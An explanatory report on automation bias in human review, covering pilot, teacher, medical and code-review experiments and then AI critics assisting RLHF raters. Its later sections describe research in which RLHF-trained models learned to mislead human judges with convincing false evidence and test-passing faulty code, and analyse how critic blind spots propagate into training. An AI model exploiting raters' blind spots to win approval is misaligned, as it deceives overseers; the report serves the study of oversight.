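Beginners make omission errors too. In Skitka's experiment, students with an automated aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 0.2. The students with the aid underestimated it, believing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, yet they still relied on it too much. Learning that a tool makes mistakes may therefore not be enough to make people check. The students' task was much simpler than flying an airliner, so their results can't show whether they did better or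 worse than pilots.

Experience made no clear difference in the code-review experiment by Tufano and colleagues either, but 29 developers are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers averaged about 20 years' experience. Some were told that a colleague had proposed the mark and others that an AI grading system had. In fact, the researchers had chosen the mark themselves, and it was deliberately wrong. A list showed whether each of the five answers was correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. The fair mark was 8 for half of the teachers, which made the proposed mark too harsh, and 2 for the rest, which made it too lenient.

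A teacher who left the proposed mark unchanged would be 3 points away from the fair one. When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.38 points away if it was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased this distance by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference, and teachers ended up an average of 1.93 points away with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label.

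The proposed mark may have mattered more than the label. Even when teachers thought a colleague had been too harsh, the remaining gap averaged nearly half the original error, though the task only required counting correct answers. This looks like anchoring, but no group marked the work without a proposed mark. Some teachers may have departed from the fair mark for their own reasons, such as not wanting to give a student 2 out of 10.

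The effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with years of teaching. It was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but not among teachers without these characteristics. Older teachers tend to have more experience, so the age and experience results are somewhat hard to reconcile. The differences between groups were also uncertain, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution in interpreting them. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that people who are comfortable with technology will be better at catching its mistakes.

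It is less clear why the AI's harsh marks were more persuasive. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers saw a strict AI as more competent, but the teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague, whether its mark was harsh or lenient. They gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so that choice may have influenced the ratings.

Experts can also underuse a tool. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which showing professional radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, whereas giving them more information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Agreement can therefore mislead even someone who doesn't trust the tool much, because they may take a shared mistake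 as confirmation.

### Does using a tool erode skill?

If a tool does much of the searching, reviewers may get worse at searching on their own. More years on the job would then no longer mean more skill, at least for reviewers who spent those years using the tool.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and hospitals track the detection rate, which is the share of patients found to have at least one. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared examinations done without AI before and after doctors began using AI routinely. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If the two groups of patients were equally likely to have adenomas, the doctors were missing about a fifth of the patients they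 would once have identified.

The main weakness of the study is that other changes could explain the results, which is why Sánchez classes before-and-after comparisons like this one as a signal for further research. For instance, the later patients may have been healthier, or the doctors may have had more examinations to fit into each day. A comparison with doctors who had not used AI over the same period would help show how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

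Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Someone used to prompts may look less carefully without them at first, then recover after a few weeks. To tell a change of habit from a loss of ability, researchers would need to keep testing the doctors after they stopped using AI.

Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate while doctors were using it, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. Patients examined with AI may therefore still be better off despite the possible loss, which would matter most when the AI was unavailable or failed to mark an adenoma.

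In the batch of 1,000, the independent reviewer finds 24 of the 30 errors that the tool missed. If that reviewer's skill fell by a fifth, they would find about 19. This loss is far smaller than the one from relying on flags, since the reliant reviewer finds only three. But a decline in skill could still weaken a team's checks on its tool. If everyone available for blind review has spent years working with flags, their verdicts will be a poorer reference standard, even with the flags hidden.

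Researchers have studied the same problem in pilots for longer. Young, Fanjoy and Suckow (2006), in *Impact of Glass Cockpit Experience on Manual Flight*, tested 110 experienced pilots in a training simulator with traditional dials. Those who were more likely to use automated modes were worse at cross-checking their instruments and at flying manually. Automation may have weakened these skills, or pilots who were already weaker may have preferred to use it.

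Casner (2014) found that some skills last better than others. As Werfelman (2015) describes, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. They could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising when an instrument had failed.

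Of these tasks, recognising a failed instrument is probably the most similar to catching an unflagged error. Casner also found that pilots' performance on the mental tasks was related to how often they thought about other things while the automation was flying. Whether pilots retain those skills may therefore depend less on how many hours they use automation than on whether they follow what it is doing.

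## Do training, incentives or a different order of work reduce reliance?

Experience alone does not reliably make people check what a tool leaves unflagged, so researchers have tried training, warnings, bonuses and hiding the flags until the reviewer has made a judgement. In 2010, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Experiments before and after that review had more mixed results. Some training changes what people do, but often only for the kind of failure it covers, and omission errors have been harder to reduce than commission errors.

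### Learning about automation bias

The journal paper *Automation bias and errors* (2000) describes a second experiment with the simulated aircraft, which Skitka's report for NASA also covers. In it, 144 students took part, 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

One group was told they could check the aid's instructions against the other instruments, and a second was told they must. A third group was also told they must, and learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid both.

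The third group, which received an explanation of the problem, made an average of 2.6 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.8 for students told that they could check and 3.3 for those told that they must. The explanation helped where simply ordering students to check did not, but the third group still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

None of the training clearly affected omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. With about 32 individuals or pairs in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter. Still, the difference is plausible, because a wrong instruction can prompt people to use their training, whereas nothing prompts them when the aid fails to announce an event.

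Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction, but this made no difference to either kind of error. It was unlikely to reduce omission errors, because it never appeared when the aid gave no instruction. In the batch of 1,000 items, a reminder attached to the flags would likewise appear on the 100 flagged items but on none of the 30 errors that the tool missed. Having a second crew member didn't help either, though that person also had to work through a sheet of multiplication problems.

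### Meeting failures in practice

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared telling people that an automated aid can fail with letting them experience its failures. The participants were 23 engineering students who ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could call up the readings they needed to check its work, but each reading took a mouse click and vanished after ten seconds.

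During training, all participants were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten practice faults. These participants had to record the faults they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback, so they knew about the misses. In the test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

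| | Only heard that failures could happen | Also met two misses in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings checked per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about three-quarters | about three-quarters |

This is the clearest reduction in omission errors from any of these training experiments, although 80% and 18% represent only about eight people and two. The groups were level by the second miss, presumably because the others had learned the same lesson from the first. Training therefore let people learn it when a mistake did no harm. That matters a lot when the first miss could be a cancer, but not much if reviewers soon discover the tool's failures anyway. However, reviewers rarely hear about their misses, so they may never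 learn the lesson on the job.

Encountering the aid's misses did not reduce commission errors, in which people accept a wrong diagnosis. The two groups checked the aid's diagnoses about equally, looking at an average of 60% of the relevant readings, and accepted the wrong one about equally often. People who rejected it had been checking more thoroughly all along. But about a fifth of those who accepted it had looked at every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so more checking would not have prevented their error.

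Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that did the reverse, exposing people to wrong diagnoses in training. These people later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard a warning, but they did not monitor more when the aid reported no fault.

In another experiment, 45 participants trained for three and a half hours with an aid that was fully reliable, one that missed faults, or one that misdiagnosed them. They were tested a week later. Those who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. After training, the groups also trusted the aid to different degrees, but those differences disappeared during the three-hour test.

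Practice for people who review flagged code or scans should therefore include both false flags and unflagged errors, with feedback on each. A team that plants errors to measure its reviewers could also use those errors for training by telling the reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. How often reviewers would need a refresher is unknown.

### Warning people that the tool is fallible

A one-sentence warning is quicker to give than hours of training. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested warnings on people with no medical training, who learned to spot a few kinds of mass and then searched mammograms for them. Red boxes correctly marked 60% of the masses. For another 20%, the box was in the wrong place, and the remaining 20% were in images with no box. A quarter of the images without a mass also had a box.

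In the first experiment, half of the 40 participants read that the boxes greatly help people find cancer, and half read that the boxes are likely to make people miss a cancer if used incorrectly. The two groups did equally well.

The second experiment, with 40 new participants, used much blunter wording. One group read that the boxes were accurate and to use them, while the other read that the boxes were often incorrect and to ignore them. The warned group missed fewer cancers when a box was in the wrong place and raised fewer false alarms when a box appeared on a healthy image. They did just as well as the other group when the box was right.

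Both omission and commission errors fell with the warning, but the drop in misses occurred in images where a box marked the wrong spot. The warning made no clear difference when a cancer was in an image with no box, which is the usual situation for an unflagged error. The experiment also had no group with neutral instructions, so some of the gap may exist because the encouragement made one group worse.

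In the third experiment, only 10% of the images contained a cancer. The warning still reduced false alarms but no longer reduced misses. Cancer is far rarer in real screening, so the third experiment is the better guide to what a warning would do there.

People told to ignore the boxes still benefited from the correct ones. Kunar and Watson suggest that a bright box attracts attention whether or not the person wants to look. A written list of comments on a code change is easier to ignore, so reviewers given the same instruction might miss the correct flags as well as the wrong ones.

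### Doctors trained to question AI

A 20-hour course is a more serious attempt than any of these. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed one covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with the usual references. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

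Doctors given the altered recommendations named the correct diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 90% for the others. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were also 14 points lower after adjustment. Only half of their cases contained errors, so the drop in correct first choices in those cases was probably about twice the average, or nearly 30 percentage points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants chose to use it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

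This shows that doctors can still make commission errors after taking the course. The trial doesn't show whether the course helped, because every doctor in the trial had taken it. Untrained doctors might have done even worse.

In a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept the training and added cues at the moment of decision. They gave 72 doctors trained to use AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious deliberate errors. Half of the doctors were also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light beside each recommendation. Each rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval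 1.4 to 13.9).

The result is encouraging, but the traffic light is itself a flag. Unlike a general warning, it indicates which recommendations to doubt, and doctors could come to rely on it in the same way. If all three models shared a mistake with ChatGPT, the light would be green on a wrong recommendation. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the light together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The light seems more likely to have helped, because the benchmark figure was the same for every case.

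### Bonuses, effort and accountability

If people rely on flags to save effort, paying them to be accurate might help, and making corrections laborious should do harm. Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested both ideas on 2,784 online workers in *Bias in the Loop* (2025; published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026). Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and decided whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves, and they scored only the last seven, four of which were wrong.

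In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, half of the workers could reject a figure with one click, while the others also had to type the correct one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures, but they rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the researchers found no effect on accuracy after adjusting for differences between the workers. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject anything, as they also are when errors are rare. The researchers suggest, but did not test, having one group judge the figures and another correct those it rejects, so that rejecting a figure takes the judge no extra effort.

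Offering a bonus made no meaningful difference. The bonus was £0.75 on top of a £1.95 payment, and only the most accurate tenth of workers would receive it, so a larger or more attainable reward might work better. Workers may also have been trying as hard as they could already. They caught 82% of figures with a misspelt or invented number but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counts as a valid figure, and a bonus can't give workers the knowledge they need to recognise that second kind of error.

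Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong had no effect on how workers treated the rest. That seems to conflict with the spacecraft experiment, where experiencing failures early made trainees much more alert. One difference is that the experimenter in the spacecraft study told trainees which faults they had missed, while Beck and colleagues describe no such feedback. Without feedback, reviewers learn nothing about the tool from errors they don't notice.

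Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more than bonuses. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered questions about their views of AI and automation. The more sceptical workers caught more wrong figures and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes can't be assigned at random, so the result doesn't show that making people more sceptical would make them more accurate.

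In a simulator experiment, Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance. This had no significant effect, although pilots who already felt accountable made fewer errors. The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, so a team that makes reviewers explain their decisions afterwards may hear about checks that the reviewers never made.

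### Judging before seeing the flags

A team can withhold the tool's answer until reviewers have given their own, instead of asking them to resist it. Agudo and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants in simulated criminal cases, with advice from a supposed AI system either before or after they gave a verdict. Wrong advice harmed their judgments more when it came first. According to the University of New Hampshire article on human review of language models, the usual order, in which the system's assessment comes first, leads mostly to "blind agreement". That claim is stronger than some other evidence supports, since the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study often resisted wrong suggestions.

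The same order seems to reduce omission errors. According to Kunar and Watson, people in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* missed fewer cancers when the software's boxes appeared after they had examined the mammogram than when the boxes were there from the start. The British readers who did badly on unmarked cancers were told to look at the films first, but they had access to the marks throughout. Hiding the marks until people have looked is evidently more effective than asking them to look first.

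Judging a case before seeing advice doesn't fully protect people from being misled. In Rainey's study, radiographers and students gave their own verdicts first, but wrong advice still misled some of them. For omission errors, the remedy is the British screening rule that readers may not withdraw a finding after seeing the computer's marks, although this also preserves the reader's own false alarms.

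Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three ways of slowing people down: having them decide before seeing the AI's advice, making them wait for the advice, and showing it only on request. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations to the advice did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so reviewers who are free to choose how they work may avoid them. Even when a first judgement is compulsory, a hurried reviewer can enter a careless one and wait for the tool's answer.

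The extra time needed to review items before seeing the flags depends mostly on how much time the flags would have saved. In the batch of 1,000, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each item needs about 33 hours. If the flags then appear, 43 of them are on items the reviewer passed, and checking those again takes less than an hour and a half. Fourteen of the 43 mark real errors, so the reviewer could find 94 errors instead of 80.

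If visible flags made the reviewer 23% faster, as they did for the brain-imaging specialists in Kim and Schramm's experiment, the batch would take about 26 hours. Judging first would take about nine hours more, including the second look, and would find 21 more errors than the reliant reviewer and the tool do. That is about 26 minutes per extra error, if hiding the flags does make a reliant reviewer independent.

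Having people work before they see the tool's output adds more time when the tool does part of the work as well as checking it, as the parser did for the Czech annotators. It may add almost no time in code review, since GPT-4's comments didn't save the developers in Tufano's experiment any time.

### Rejecting correct flags

Any measure that makes people doubt a tool may also make them doubt it when it is right. Let *r* be the tool's recall, *c* the share of its correct flags that the reviewer accepts, and *u* the share of its missed errors that the reviewer finds. The recall of the two together is

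*r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × *u*

The reliant reviewer catches 73% of errors (0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.10). Suppose that after training, the same reviewer rejects a tenth of the correct flags. Out of 100 errors, the reviewer now misses seven of the 70 that were flagged, and must find at least 11 of the 30 unflagged errors, instead of three, to catch more than before. Rejecting more of the false flags would also help, but it wouldn't recover the missed errors.

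Scepticism can help less and harm more when the tool is better. If the tool flags 90 of 100 errors, a reviewer who rejects a tenth of its correct flags misses nine errors that it caught. Only ten errors remain unflagged, and a reviewer who used to find one of them would have to find all ten to make up for those nine.

Experiments can hide this drawback by using a tool that is wrong unusually often. In Beck's task, more than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favoured people who were ready to reject them. A hypothetical sceptic might catch 75% of wrong figures and accept 70% of right ones, while a more trusting worker catches 65% and accepts 80%. On Beck's mix of figures, the sceptic would be slightly more accurate, at 73% compared with 71%. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the sceptic's accuracy would be 70% and the trusting worker's 79%, although the sceptic would still catch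 more of the AI's mistakes.

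## What happens when AI critics help people judge AI output?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a chatbot's answers and AI developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly. If a rater misses an error, the bad answer counts as a good example when developers train the next model.

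Raters easily miss errors in long or technical answers. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that as ChatGPT improves, its mistakes become subtler and harder for raters to spot. OpenAI responded by building AI critics, models that read an answer and comment on what is wrong with it. Each comment is a flag with an explanation that the rater can accept or reject.

### The first critics

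In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested an early AI critic on summaries of stories and articles. Reviewers listed as many faults as they could in each summary, either alone or with up to eight comments from the critic. A model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote the others, deliberately hiding a flaw in some of them.

People listed about 50% more faults with the critic's help. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% when they worked alone. They also found the deliberately hidden flaws 45% of the time instead of 27%, so they weren't just accepting plausible complaints. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, and 73% of the unassisted ones. The share of invalid criticisms therefore hardly changed, but their number rose because people listed more faults.

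People who had the critic's help took most of the flaws they listed from its comments, and they edited only 15% of the comments they used. They were told to read only as much of the original text as they needed, which may have encouraged them to rely on the comments. Saunders and colleagues did not report separately how often people found flaws that the critic had missed.

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that reviewed ChatGPT's code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into code and then rated critics' comments. Because they had planted the bugs, they could tell whether a comment had caught them. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without AI help. Those reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and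 spent about 50 minutes on each review.

The researchers also used naturally occurring bugs that an earlier rater had found in ChatGPT's code. Contractors compared reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

| | Coverage of serious problems | False or trivial problems | Preferred to a review by a person alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest | |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most | 62.8% |
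| Person starting from CriticGPT's comments | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between | 60.4% |

Reviews by contractors working with CriticGPT contained fewer false problems than CriticGPT's own reviews but were no more complete, because contractors often deleted its comments and less often added their own. These results leave out naturally occurring bugs that earlier raters had missed, which are the bugs raters most need help finding.

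McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. In 24% of the cases where the critic reported a problem, a second rater who read its comment agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without the critic, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two rates are not directly comparable because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

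The critic did not clearly help on difficult competition problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, and the critic often missed the bugs in the incorrect one.

Critics can also add errors to the ratings. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabel answers after reading critiques that describe nonexistent problems. Filtering out false criticisms automatically is difficult even with newer models. In *PremiseCheck*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 check comments from reviews of scientific papers, with access to the full paper. Its scores would identify the factually wrong comment in a pair of one wrong and one correct comment 63% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

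OpenAI's later code reviewer can search a whole project and run its code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that they accepted slightly lower recall to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and developers alter the code after 46% of those comments. These figures don't measure how many bugs remain in the 64% of changes that received no comments.

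Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" because teams might treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. They also report that fewer accepted changes need bug fixes later, but give no figure. To train Codex, they use separate automatic checks designed to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms.

### Which kinds of help mislead raters?

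How a tool presents its help can affect how much people rely on it. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), warns that raters "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at DeepMind by having people check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate.

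An AI fact-checker checked each sentence 50 times. Each time, it searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave the most common verdict. Ten groups, averaging 72 raters each, saw different parts of its output or worked without help. The following results are for the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident.

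| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly lower |
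| Verdict and confidence | Significantly higher | Significantly lower |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing raters the evidence without the AI's conclusion was the only kind of help that improved their accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right but misled raters when it was wrong, even though they had seen several warnings that the AI's information could be misleading. Showing only the verdict caused no clear over-reliance, although a larger study might have found some.

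Jain and colleagues then combined the AI's verdicts with people's. The AI was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided raters. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters could also see the evidence.

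However, this method sends people only the sentences on which the AI is unsure. The published figures imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences it judged without a human rater. Those 125 are roughly three-quarters of the mistakes left in the best combined result. Better assistance for raters can't correct them, because no rater sees those sentences.

The benefits of assistance also changed with practice. By a later round with the same pool of raters, individual accuracy without assistance had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. On the 280 least certain sentences, showing raters evidence no longer helped, and showing them everything, including the AI's reasoning and verdict, made them less accurate overall. A form of help that works for new raters could therefore make them less accurate once they have more practice.

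A larger study suggests that over-reliance isn't limited to fact-checking. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting lies and identifying unsafe plans by AI agents. Some raters worked alone, others chose among three answers suggested by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and a third group worked through questions that Gemini had split into smaller parts, many of them already answered. Three raters judged each item under each condition.

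Raters' overall accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's parts. With help, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that Sonnet got wrong, and from 36.2% to 21.8% on items that Gemini got wrong. Accuracy rose on items the models got right, which hid these losses in the overall averages.

Raters without help corrected Sonnet on 12.7% of all items, while raters who saw its suggestions did so on about 7%. When one of the three suggestions was right and Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they may have found its wrong answer more convincing on its merits.

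Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison was observational, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed to the drop. The models' advice during the task could also differ from the separate answers used to score them. Still, the drop in cases the models got wrong is large, and it fits DeepMind's finding that showing raters an AI's conclusions can mislead them.

### Training on human approval

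If raters approve wrong answers, training on their approval may teach a model to be convincing instead of correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after RLHF. The models answered questions about long stories and wrote programs, and people had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

For the story questions, the researchers used one reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about the stories and another trained on users' general preferences between chatbot answers. For programs, the reward depended on passing two tests meant to imitate the simple checks people tended to make.

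| | Wrong answers people accepted before training | Wrong answers people accepted after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Story questions, reward for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People's overall approval of the models' output rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' correctness barely improved. On questions about stories, the trained models produced more convincing false evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the tests that people wrote. People spent at least as long judging the trained models' programs as they did the earlier models' programs, so haste can't explain the higher approval.

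These results are weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than they appear. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the stories at all. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

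Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward version of the story task with these problems fixed and a newer model, and training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human judgements or rerun the other two versions. They also accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

The flawed set-up is still informative about cases where raters and critics both overlook an error. They are in a similar position to a reward model without access to the story, which can't distinguish a correct answer from a well-argued wrong one. Training may then favour whatever makes the wrong answer sound good, even if the rest of the ratings are accurate.

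### How a missed error reaches the next model

If the 1,000 items are a chatbot's answers and the flags come from an AI critic, the reliant reviewer ends up labeling 27 of the 100 wrong answers "good" and 27 correct answers "bad".

A reward model then learns from these labels. Nearly all the answers with the kinds of error that the critic catches are labelled "bad", but only three of the 30 answers with errors it missed are (10%, compared with 3% of sound answers). The labels therefore do little to train the reward model to give answers with unflagged errors a lower score.

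Next, developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Suppose this removes 90% of the errors the critic can catch but none of the others. If the critic and reviewer work as before, the next 1,000 answers would break down as follows.

| | First chatbot | Next chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors the critic catches | 70 | 7 |
| Errors the critic misses | 30 | 30 |
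| Total errors | 100 | 37 |
| Errors the critic and reviewer find | 73 | 10 |
| Wrong answers labelled good | 27 | 27 |
| Critic's recall | 70% | 19% |

The number of errors found falls by 86%, but the true number falls by only 63%, so the ratings overstate the chatbot's improvement. The critic hasn't changed, but its recall drops to 19% because most of the remaining errors are kinds it never caught. If those errors also make answers more appealing, as an invented statistic might, training could make them more common.

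Developers may then use the same labels to train a new critic. Because the 27 wrong answers are labeled as good, flagging one counts as a mistake, and the critic learns to leave similar errors unflagged. The next reviewer sees no flag on those errors and is likely to pass them too.

Results from CriticGPT give some support for this last step. McAleese and colleagues found that the model learned to omit many kinds of error that were rare among the bugs people had planted for its training. This happened because of a gap in the training examples, not because reviewers relied on flags, but mislabeled errors leave a similar gap. Planted errors avoid mislabeling because their correct label is known whether or not anyone finds them.

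### Can assisted ratings still be better?

Assisted ratings can still be better than unaided ones, because people miss many errors by themselves. In the example, a rater who finds half of the 100 errors alone would label 50 wrong answers "good", compared with 27 for the reliant reviewer using the critic. Assistance reduces the number of wrong labels on bad answers if the rater would otherwise find fewer than 73 errors. The independent reviewer finds 80, so replacing that person's ratings with the reliant reviewer's would raise the number of missed errors from 20 to 27.

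Which errors people miss also matters. If unaided raters miss half of every kind of error, they still label the other half "bad", and a reward model with enough examples can learn to give such answers lower scores. Reviewers who rely on a critic pass 90% of the errors it misses, so a reward model has a much harder time learning to score those answers lower. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones that harm training.

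Unaided people also have consistent blind spots. In Shi's study, people who hadn't seen the models' answers were still wrong on more than 60% of the items the models got wrong. Training the next model on unaided ratings therefore may not teach it to avoid those errors.

The most direct test would be to train otherwise identical models on ratings made with and without a critic, then compare the models' answers. McAleese and colleagues call this the ideal evaluation but say it is expensive. A useful third rating method would have raters judge the answers before seeing the critic's comments. Each method should get the same number of paid hours and a random share of the same pool of answers.

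The final comparison also needs a reference standard that doesn't come from the critic or the raters. This could be a thorough set of hidden tests for code, or the judgments of experts with more time and better sources for factual answers. The evaluators should separately count the kinds of error the critic misses, since those could increase even if the total falls.

Developers can first compare the ratings without training models on them, using answers whose errors are already known. If raters assisted by an AI critic let through fewer errors overall than unassisted raters, without letting through more of the errors the critic didn't flag or rejecting more sound answers, their ratings are the better choice for training. If they let through fewer errors overall but more of the unflagged ones, developers would need to train a model on each set of ratings and compare the models to find out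 which ratings work better.
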